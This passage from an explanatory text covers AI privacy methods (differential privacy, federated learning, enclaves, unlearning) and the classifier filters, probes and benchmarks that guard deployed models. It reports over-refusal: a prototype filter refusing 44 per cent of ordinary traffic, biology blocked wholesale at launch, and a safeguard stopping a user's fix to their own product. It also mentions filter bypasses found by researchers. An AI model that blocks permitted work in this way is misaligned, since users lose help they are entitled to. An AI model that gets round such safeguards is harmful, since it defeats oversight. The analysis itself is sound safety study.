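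Noise of 0.61C would be too little to hide a piece of text if an observer knew it was in the batch. Much of the remaining protection comes from choosing each batch at random. The collection had 13 trillion tokens, so a given piece had only about a one in 25,000 chance of entering any one batch.

Clipping each gradient separately takes extra computation, and large batches take more. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without privacy protection. They also found that loosening the privacy budget brings diminishing benefits unless developers also add computing power or data.

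### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person or document. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. They consider it better to protect each user when developers can tell which data belong to whom, but this is seldom possible with text from the web.

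Repeated text gets weaker protection than an ε of 2, because the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times, though they sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. For a short text that entered seven sequences, the basic rule gives an ε of 14, which allows odds of over a million to one.

The developers also tested VaultGemma directly for memorisation. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted both exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10 per cent of the text differed. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount, with lower rates in newer versions. The developers found no memorisation in VaultGemma, even though it used the older Gemma 2 recipe. Finding none in a million samples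 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million. The test would also miss a diagnosis that the model could paraphrase but not quote.

Protecting privacy made the model considerably worse. The table compares it with the non-private Gemma 3 1B and with OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. The first four rows are from Sinha and colleagues. For the last two, Ramesh and colleagues had each model write encyclopedia articles and used software to check their claims.

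| Test (per cent correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Judging social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in articles about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google says the result is comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. A better comparison for the last two rows is Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma. It scored 49.4 and 50.3 per cent, but has about twice as many parameters.

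VaultGemma was the largest openly available model with private pretraining when Google released it, and it still seems to be. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) uses it as the privately pretrained model in a comparison of four models. Google has also privately fine-tuned larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software library for private training, mentions some with several billion parameters, fine-tuned on thousands of machines. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the same library to businesses that want to fine-tune on their own records.

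Private fine-tuning needs far fewer resources than private pretraining and suits a clinic with a confidential archive, but it protects only that archive. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model still retains anything it memorised in pretraining.

### Private training and false statements

Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model tends to write false statements where it lacks facts, rather than leave gaps. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its pretraining data, then had it write articles on some of the same topics.

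On AI topics, 32.9 per cent of the claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent were correct with an ε of 16 and 31.6 per cent with an ε of 8. On science topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 52.1 to 56.1 per cent, and private fine-tuning raised it to about 53.5 per cent at either ε. Privacy therefore removed most of the gain, even though these privacy budgets offer only a weak formal guarantee. Some of the differences are small, and the one between ordinary and private fine-tuning on AI topics was not clearly significant at ε = 16. Five graduate students checked a sample of claims by hand and also found more unsupported claims from the private model. They often disagreed with the software about individual claims, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

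The noise is a plausible explanation. Ramesh and colleagues show its effect in a very simple model that counts which word follows which. If such a model has seen "Ann eats rice" three times and never seen Ann with beans, fish or soup, its counts are 3, 0, 0 and 0. Random noise might turn them into 2.6, 0.8, −1.1 and 0.6, and the negative count becomes 0. The model now gives rice a probability of 65 per cent instead of 100, and splits the rest between beans and soup, which it never saw with Ann. The privately fine-tuned language models also spread probability over more possible next words.

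Ramesh and colleagues then tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained version learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at 13 or below it learned nothing even with 60. The facts filled only 580 sentences per pass. Noise interferes more with learning when there are few examples to average over, so a large training run would probably need fewer repetitions relative to its size.

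Private training could therefore replace Anna's true diagnosis with an invented one, so a hospital using a privately tuned model needs a separate source of facts. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that post-training might help, but they did not test whether it could train such a model to respond "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer.

### Federated learning

Federated learning lets a developer train a model on data that stay where people created them. In the usual design, a server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains it briefly on local text and returns only the parameter changes. If three phones return changes of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5 for one parameter, the server applies the average, +0.2.

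In federated learning, the update a phone sends can still reveal the text it was computed from. If Anna's phone is the only one whose update makes "dialysis" more likely after "my next", anyone who sees that update can guess that she is receiving dialysis. Developers therefore combine federated learning with a way to hide individual updates, and with differential privacy to limit what the finished model reveals.

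Large models are also hard to train with federated learning. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is too much to send to millions of phones for every round of training. Federated learning is more practical for small models, or for fine-tuning that changes only a small adapter.

Google uses federated learning for Gboard, the Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) explains a new design that Google Research announced in October 2026. Phones now upload encrypted data, and a policy tied to each upload limits which programs may process it. Software on protected chips holds the keys, and a public log lists the permitted programs. Google reports faster training and better accuracy with a smaller privacy budget, partly because training no longer has to wait until enough phones are available.

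The change removes the simplest promise of federated learning, that the data never leave the phone. In return, outsiders can now verify the differential privacy guarantee. Under the older design, users had to trust that Google's server added the noise.

Organisations can also cooperate in this way. *Data privacy and security in Large Language model* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues) describes work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In one method, the owner of the data runs the first layers of a model on its own computers, adds noise to the resulting numbers, and sends them to the company that trains the rest of the model. On a test with financial news, the model lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, but an attacker could still correctly recover about half of the words, which is far too many for a medical file.

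### Computing on split or encrypted data

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. For example, three clinics with 13, 7 and 5 dialysis patients might want to know only the total. Each clinic splits its number into two random-looking shares, chosen so that the last two digits of their sum give the number, and sends one share to each of two servers run by different organisations.

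| Clinic | Patients | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 13 | 41 | 72 |
| East | 7 | 65 | 42 |
| South | 5 | 88 | 17 |
| Sum, without hundreds | 25 | 94 | 31 |

The servers publish 94 and 31, which add up to 125. Dropping the hundreds leaves 25. Neither server could work out any clinic's number from its own shares, but the two could if they colluded.

Addition is easy because each server can do it alone. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every token it generates. It also uses operations that are even harder to do this way, such as finding the largest of several numbers. The method is therefore much more practical for matching and counting records than for running a chatbot.

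Zhang and colleagues describe such matching between ByteDance, which had about a thousand facts on each of a billion users, and a financial institution, which had labels for about a million customers. The two wanted to train a model on the people they had in common without either side learning who those people were. Sending ByteDance's data unencrypted over their slow connection would have taken 7.4 days, while the protected matching took 17 hours and 50 minutes. These are the company's own figures and cover only the matching step.

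Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on data it cannot read. RSA, a well-known encryption method, has this property for multiplication. In a toy version, anyone can encrypt a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 64 leaves a remainder of 31. A server that receives only 8 and 31 multiplies them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The owner of the secret key decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder again, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4.

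Running a language model requires both addition and multiplication, and the encryption schemes that support both add noise to the encrypted numbers for security. The noise grows with each operation, so the computer must repeatedly run a slow step to reduce it. Computing on encrypted numbers this way is typically orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing. That can be acceptable for looking up one entry in a database, but rarely for a conversation with a large model.

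Faster methods protect less. Zhang and colleagues hide the words of a request by adding noise to the numbers that represent them, then fine-tune the model to handle the noise. They report that this protects about 58 per cent of tokens and reduces accuracy by less than 3.5 per cent. For document search, they encrypt the numbers in a way that roughly preserves the distances between them. The share of correct results falls by only 0.4 to 4 percentage points. But the company storing the documents can still see which ones are similar, and someone who knows what a few of them contain could make good guesses about the rest.

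### Trusted hardware

Most companies that offer private use of large models rely on trusted hardware. A special processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Inside the enclave, the data are unencrypted and the model runs at nearly normal speed.

Remote attestation gives the user evidence that the right program is running in the enclave. When someone asks about her dialysis, her phone requests a statement from the enclave's processor, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in. The statement contains a fingerprint of the loaded program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. If the fingerprint is on a public list of approved ones, the phone encrypts the question so that only that enclave can open it.

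Apple has run such a service, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) covers its expansion to Google's data centres and Nvidia's chips. Apple keeps a permanent record of every machine there and publishes the software for inspection. For components that could leak user data, it requires confirmation from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest supplier could not defeat the check alone.

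Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, used to erase everything at the end of a task. Google plans to store encrypted memories for each user, with the keys only on the user's own devices, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). OpenAI began testing its own service, Private Inference, with a small group of businesses in November 2026. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from the Russian news site iXBT, describes it as a form of confidential computing, the industry's name for this use of hardware. OpenAI has not disclosed the technical details, as IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* notes, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong its protection is.

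The slowdown appears to be small. OLLM (2025), a company that sells access to protected models, puts it at around 0.5 to 5 per cent. A vendor's announcement is weak evidence for the exact figure, but large companies would be unlikely to offer these services to the public if the slowdown were close to that of homomorphic encryption.

Users of these faster services have to trust more parties. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that the services fall short of end-to-end encryption because users still depend on the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that look for abuse. A flaw in the chip could expose every conversation on it. The protection is still worth having, the post points out, because a company that cannot read its users' conversations has much less to hand over in a lawsuit. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats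 in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*.

### Deleting data from a trained model

If Anna asks a developer to delete her data, the developer can easily remove her forum posts from the training collection, which helps with the next model. But training has already adjusted the current model's parameters to her posts and all the other data at the same time, so the developer can't remove her data by deleting a particular set of parameters.

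Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of particular data, such as one person's posts, from a trained model. The strictest version produces a model that could equally well have come from training without those posts. Retraining from scratch achieves this but requires repeating the whole training run. A developer can reduce the retraining needed by dividing the data among, for example, 20 separate models and combining their answers. Deleting one post then means retraining only one of the 20. However, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for language models.

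Other methods need less computation and adjust the finished model. The developer collects the material to remove, known as the forget set, and trains the model to be less likely to produce it, while also training it on other text to preserve its abilities. Like training a model to refuse, this may make the information harder to extract without removing it.

Unlearning can also go too far. Suppose a model is made to unlearn that Anna is on dialysis. If it then puts her chance of being on dialysis at 0.001 per cent, but any stranger's at 2 per cent, anyone who compares the two can tell that somebody wanted the fact removed. Successful unlearning would make the model give Anna the same probability as a stranger.

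The developer also has to decide what the request covers. Anna's own posts are easy to identify, but her sister may have written about the illness, and a newspaper may have mentioned it in a story about the clinic. To remove the fact itself, the developer must find every version, including those without her name. That means searching for her medical details and keeping them in a forget set, at least for a while.

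Checking whether a model has unlearned personal data is difficult because the ideal comparison is with a model retrained without that data, and the developer was trying to avoid retraining. Afdideh and colleagues list unlearning among the open challenges in adapting models, and Google Research published a new framework for auditing it in June 2026. A developer that promises deletion should therefore say whether it will remove the data from future training, change the current model, or add a filter that blocks the answer.

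Differential privacy reduces the need for unlearning. If a fact occurs in one protected record and ε is small, the model is already close to one trained without that record. Another option is to keep personal records only in a database with access rules, where deleting a row is straightforward.

### Confidentiality and other values

These methods protect confidentiality, which matters a great deal to Anna, but they do very little for other human values, even though supporters of technical governance sometimes count them among the ways to align a model with those values. Jiang and colleagues make a similar separation in their survey of AI governance. They place privacy under "derivative security", which covers the harms that arise when a system interacts with the world, and value alignment under "ethical security".

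Private training does not ensure fairness, because it preserves whatever many records have in common, which often includes prejudice. If thousands of web pages describe nurses as women and surgeons as men, no single page matters much, so the model learns the stereotype as easily as it learns grammar, despite the added noise. The results of Ramesh and colleagues suggest that private training also makes models less truthful. It does not prevent a model from answering a frightened patient coldly, either.

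The methods also work regardless of the computation's purpose. Zhang and colleagues report that one ByteDance business used federated learning to improve its recommendations with data about another's users. The system processed a billion examples from 200 million users a day, and clicks rose by 1.45 per cent. The arrangement may have kept the data confidential, but encryption can't resolve the ethical question of whether those users wanted their habits used to make another product harder to put down.

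Private training may itself be unfair. Suppose a batch of 1,000 sentences includes 10 in a minority dialect, with gradients clipped at 1 and a noise multiplier of 5. The other 990 sentences can together push the model by up to 990, about 200 times the typical noise, while the 10 can push it by at most 10, or twice the noise. Clipping tends to add to the disadvantage because a model usually predicts an unfamiliar dialect badly. Bad predictions produce long gradients, which clipping shortens the most. Ramesh and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy*.

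Masking can also work less well for the same people. The Decoder reports that OpenAI warns its Privacy Filter is more likely to miss rare or regionally uncommon names. Someone from a small community could therefore get less privacy from the filter and less accurate results because of the noise. Measuring errors by group would reveal both problems, but developers would need to know who belongs to which group, which is often the kind of information they are trying to hide.

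### Privacy against inspection

Privacy protections make data harder to check. A developer who trains a model on messages from millions of phones without seeing them can't look for slurs, wrong labels or missing dialects. Protecting users' conversations with the model makes misuse harder to detect, because a secure enclave that hides a patient's questions about her illness also hides a stalker's questions about her.

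In September 2026, OpenAI began to introduce Private Safety Processing for business customers whose prompts and answers it does not keep. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), the older safeguards judge each request by itself, while the new system looks for patterns across related requests. For example, ten questions about a woman's gym, car and working hours could each look harmless but be worrying together. The data stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's under a planned option in which the customer holds the encryption keys. When the system raises an alert, the customer sees all of it, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI may keep for human review.

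In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such tools can improve safety and privacy together. This is convincing when the customer is honest. A hospital that learns an employee is using an assistant to snoop has good reason to investigate, and no outsider needs to read its patients' files. But if the customer is the abuser, it controls the evidence, and OpenAI must either act on only a category and a severity score or not act. False alarms are also a problem, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* found few details on how OpenAI would handle them. A wrongly accused customer may have to give up some privacy to prove its innocence.

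Protected computation can also make inspection easier. Companies are often reluctant to give outsiders their model's parameters, and auditors don't want a company to see their test questions in advance and train on them. The company could load its model and the auditor its questions into an enclave that runs the test and releases only the agreed results. Remote attestation would let the auditor confirm that the tested model has the same fingerprint as the one serving the public. Google's public log for Gboard already allows a limited form of inspection, since outsiders can see which programs are allowed to access the data.

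An attestation proves which program ran, but it doesn't prove that the test was any good. An auditor who receives only a score of 97 per cent can't tell whether all the failures concerned one group of patients. The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand to report results in enough detail to reveal such a pattern, but not enough to identify any patient.

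## Adding filters around the finished model

Even a well-trained model sometimes gives a harmful answer, so developers also run separate software that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Jiang and colleagues consider these checks a necessary reinforcement of training with human feedback.

### Lists, classifiers and access rules

As with training data, the simplest filter is a list, here of banned words, web addresses or images. Wang and colleagues note that the mistakes of rule-based filters are easy to explain, though this helps only people who can see the rules. OpenAI keeps a list of websites that its browsing tools may not open. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing*, established companies have ended up on it with no public way to learn why or to appeal. The article's author advises a publisher on the list, so this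 is one side's account.

A list also misses anything new. Companies search for images of child sexual abuse by comparing files with databases of known ones, which doesn't work for an image that someone has just made with AI. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that scores an image by its visual features, and human reviewers examine the images with the highest scores first. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in OpenAI's early findings, reviewers could look at 48 per cent fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones.

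Developers can filter text with an input classifier, which checks requests, and an output classifier, which checks answers. The output classifier can run while the model is still writing and stop an answer midway. When a filter finds something harmful, the service can delete the harmful words, generate a new answer, refuse, or pass the request to a less capable model. Access rules determine which filters apply to each customer.

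### One question through the chain

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 how a snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril, and attaches a lecture handout on toxins. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, saved memories and search results. The handout could therefore trigger a block even if the question alone would not.

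If the classifiers flag the request, the service sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and has its own filters. The student sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. If the request passes, Fable starts to answer, but the checks continue and can still cut the answer off.

After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus. The student can change back to Fable, but the handout is still in the conversation and may trigger the filter again. She can also edit her message or report a mistake. If she pays by use, she may pay for the blocked request too, because Anthropic charges for some refusals to discourage coordinated attacks on its filters.

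The model also assesses the conversation after answering and flags possible harm for later review, without showing the user. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Fable 5's assessments caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures exclude harmful conversations that both checks missed.

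### A million requests

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with 95 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent stops 95 of the harmful requests, but it also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 54 blocked requests is harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter would have to block only about one in every 10,500 harmless requests.

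A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the service blocks a request. The table gives invented figures for one filter at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 500 |
| Medium | 95 | 5,000 |
| Low | 99 | 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium blocks 300 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Lowering it from medium to low blocks 3,750 more for each additional harmful one. That tradeoff may be acceptable for stopping someone from making a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for stopping an insult.

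When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it knowingly accepted that its filters would block many harmless requests. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. At launch, Anthropic said the filters were triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions, which could still mean nearly 50,000 interruptions in a million sessions.

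Developers can reduce both kinds of error by adding a slower, more accurate check for suspicious requests. Suppose a quick check flags 98 of the 100 harmful requests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, about 50,000. Blocking every flagged request would stop too many harmless ones, so the service sends the flagged requests to the slower check. If that check confirms 97 per cent of the harmful requests it receives and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones, the service stops 95 harmful requests and blocks only 500 harmless ones. If the slower check costs 20 times as much per request as the quick one, using both costs about a tenth as much as running the slower check on everything.

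*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces this arrangement to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first step that needed little computation rejected most candidates. The slower check receives the most confusing cases, and clearing 99 per cent of harmless requests that already look suspicious is much harder than clearing 99 per cent of ordinary ones.

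### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail about its filters than most developers have. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They call these rules a constitution, which is separate from the one that describes Claude's conduct. For chemical weapons, the rules permitted topics such as high-school chemistry and common medicines, and forbade topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals.

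A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then translated and rephrased them for variety, and used the results to train two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. Including permitted categories helps the classifiers learn that a question about bleach is usually about cleaning.

At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, but they may have read part of it before it is stopped. During testing, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed the error.

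Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter system, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a method that produced answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product.

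The team then expanded the permitted categories, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The new version stopped 95 per cent of automatically generated attacks of kinds absent from its training, compared with 14 per cent stopped by the model's own training. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7 per cent.

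The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 additional refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A more serious limit is that the two main results concern different systems. People attacked the strict prototype for thousands of hours, but this study tested the usable version only with automated attacks.

Determined users have since got past such filters. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic paid one researcher $25,000 for finding a general way to bypass them, and then fixed the vulnerability.

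### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It needs both because "add the second one slowly" could come from a cake recipe or from instructions for making a poison. The exchange classifier was harder to get past, but took 50 per cent more compute to run than the older pair.

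To reduce the cost, the team added a probe as a quick first check. While a language model generates text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A higher score means harm is more likely. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation. In an example using Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word doesn't stop an answer.

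If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange classifier also checks the conversation, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the limit is zero, this score is below it and the answer continues.

The table compares four designs from the study. A "serious gap" means a method that produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

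| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious gaps per million test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the most convincing result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent only about 5.5 per cent to the exchange classifier.

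Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the new design accounts for a fall of only about a third. The older pair, as rebuilt for this study, had a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent. The two designs without a probe refused even less.

The evidence on security is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious gap. If the system were no better than the pair of exchange classifiers, chance would still produce one gap or none in about half of such tests. Its advantage over the older pair is more believable, because a system no better than that pair would get the same result about 12 per cent of the time.

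Cunningham and colleagues tested their defence on about 7,000 recorded attacks. Roughly 1.4 per cent succeeded against the probe alone, and combining the probe with a classifier lowered the rate further. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the new defence. The paper's way of reporting the share of attacks stopped also differs from that of the 2025 study.

### When a separate filter is better than more training

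A developer can change a filter without changing the main model or risking damage to its other abilities. New entries on a list can take effect the same day, while a classifier takes longer to retrain. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past one of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

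The same flexibility lets a developer correct excessive caution. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with advice from experts, then retrained the filter. Biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. This figure doesn't show whether dangerous requests now get through more often, though Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches them.

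Auditors can also test a filter without judging the main model's answers, by running it on requests that experts have labelled and counting both kinds of error. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.

Outsiders can't test a filter they don't know about. At launch, Fable 5 had a filter for requests about developing advanced language models, and it acted without notifying users. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that a visible filter takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. After criticism, the company made the filter visible, apologised, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The apology was justified, because users can't report a filter's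 mistakes if they don't know it has acted.

### When it is worse

Filters identify topics more easily than intentions. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and the research behind captopril involved isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request for help with either could come from a medical researcher or a poisoner. More training data will not help the filter much if both would word the request the same way.

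A filter may also have little information about the context of a request. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude found one that could be fixed by changing a single line, but a safeguard then blocked the fix. The filter had no reliable way to establish who owned the product.

Training is usually better than filtering when the right response is a partial answer, such as a general explanation of dialysis that leaves out the neighbour. A filter that can only allow or block a response must either withhold the explanation or reveal the neighbour's private information. Filters are more suitable for a narrow range of very dangerous content that a developer can describe in advance.

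Access rules can supply some of the missing information about users' intentions. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifts some filters on Mythos and gives it only to selected organisations. For an earlier exemption, Anthropic checked whether an organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information. A vaccine laboratory can pass such a check even though its questions look alarming.

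The checks are harder on people who work alone. Techtipsy objects to handing over an identity document and waiting several business days, perhaps without being approved. An approved employee could also misuse the model later, or a thief could use the employee's password, so the developer still has to monitor approved accounts.

Developers can reduce the need for exemptions by allowing more uses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that drop comes from a change in the rules rather than a more accurate classifier, because the model is now allowed to find weaknesses in software, though not to write code to exploit them.

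### Models that other people run

All these filters depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. A user of Claude sends requests to Anthropic's service and can't reach the model without passing the checks. But someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own machine and decides which other programs to run with it. The developer can supply a filter and require its use in the licence, but the user can leave it out, or edit it out if it's built into the same program as the model.

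The developer also doesn't see the requests, so it can't notice misuse or close an account. Techtipsy argues that criminals use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If those models are good enough for the crime, filtering a commercial service mostly inconveniences honest customers. Anthropic found that several other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same software weaknesses that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. A filter on a commercial service prevents the most harm when the service's model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't.

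Filters can still help on open-weight models when the operator wants them. A hospital that runs such a model for its staff has good reason to block answers that reveal patients' records, and a company that hosts one for paying customers can check their requests, as Anthropic does. For copies that people run privately, the developer has to rely on measures built into the model, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

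## Testing whether the model behaves as intended

A developer who has filtered the data, trained the model and put classifiers around it still doesn't know how the product will respond when a stalker asks about a neighbour's dialysis. People can word that request in countless ways, and tests can cover only some of them.

### Fixed questions and paired requests

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that developers put to every model. TruthfulQA, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing*, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, and a developer can compare this month's model with last month's. But published questions circulate on the web and can end up in the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

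Asking each question once also misses a lot. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) distinguishes reproducibility (consistency when the prompt stays the same) from robustness (consistency when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't). Both matter for the neighbour. If a model reveals the neighbour's diagnosis in one attempt out of 20, a single trial will probably show a refusal, but a stalker who asks 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of learning it.

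A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests. Testers can avoid this by using pairs of requests that differ only in the detail that should change the answer, as developers do in fine-tuning. For example, a ward nurse asks a clinic's AI assistant about a patient's dialysis schedule, and then the patient's former husband asks the same thing. The model earns a point only if it handles both requests correctly.

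With 100 pairs, a model that refuses everything handles half of the 200 requests correctly but earns no points. A model that refuses 90 of the husbands' requests and helps with 85 of the nurses' earns between 75 and 85 points, depending on whether its mistakes fall in the same pairs. The pairs need careful writing, because if the nurses' requests are all longer or more formal, a model can score well by responding to the style. Marking each answer as "refused" or "helped" also loses information when the best answer is a partial one.

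### Ratings by people

No program can score tact or clarity against an answer key, so developers ask people to judge them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64 per cent of the time.

When users ask their own questions and vote on the answers, the sample is more varied than in most benchmarks. But a vote records what the person asking liked. If one model politely declines to discuss a user's neighbour and another names the neighbour's illness, a curious user may well vote for the second, and the vote doesn't take the neighbour's view into account. Trained raters with written instructions can look for a particular fault, such as a breach of privacy, though they cost more and still disagree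 about difficult cases.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Because human ratings are slow, developers often have a language model grade the answers. MT-Bench, for example, uses models to grade conversations based on 80 sets of questions. An automated judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, but the share it flags is not the true failure rate.

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers and flags 80 for revealing private medical details, a reported failure rate of 8 per cent. The developer then tries the judge on answers that people have already labelled, and finds that it catches 90 per cent of bad answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. If p is the true share of bad answers, the reported rate should be

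0.08 = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.035

The true failure rate is therefore about 3.5 per cent. About 35 of the 1,000 answers were bad, and the judge flagged 32 of them. Its other 48 flags were mistakes.

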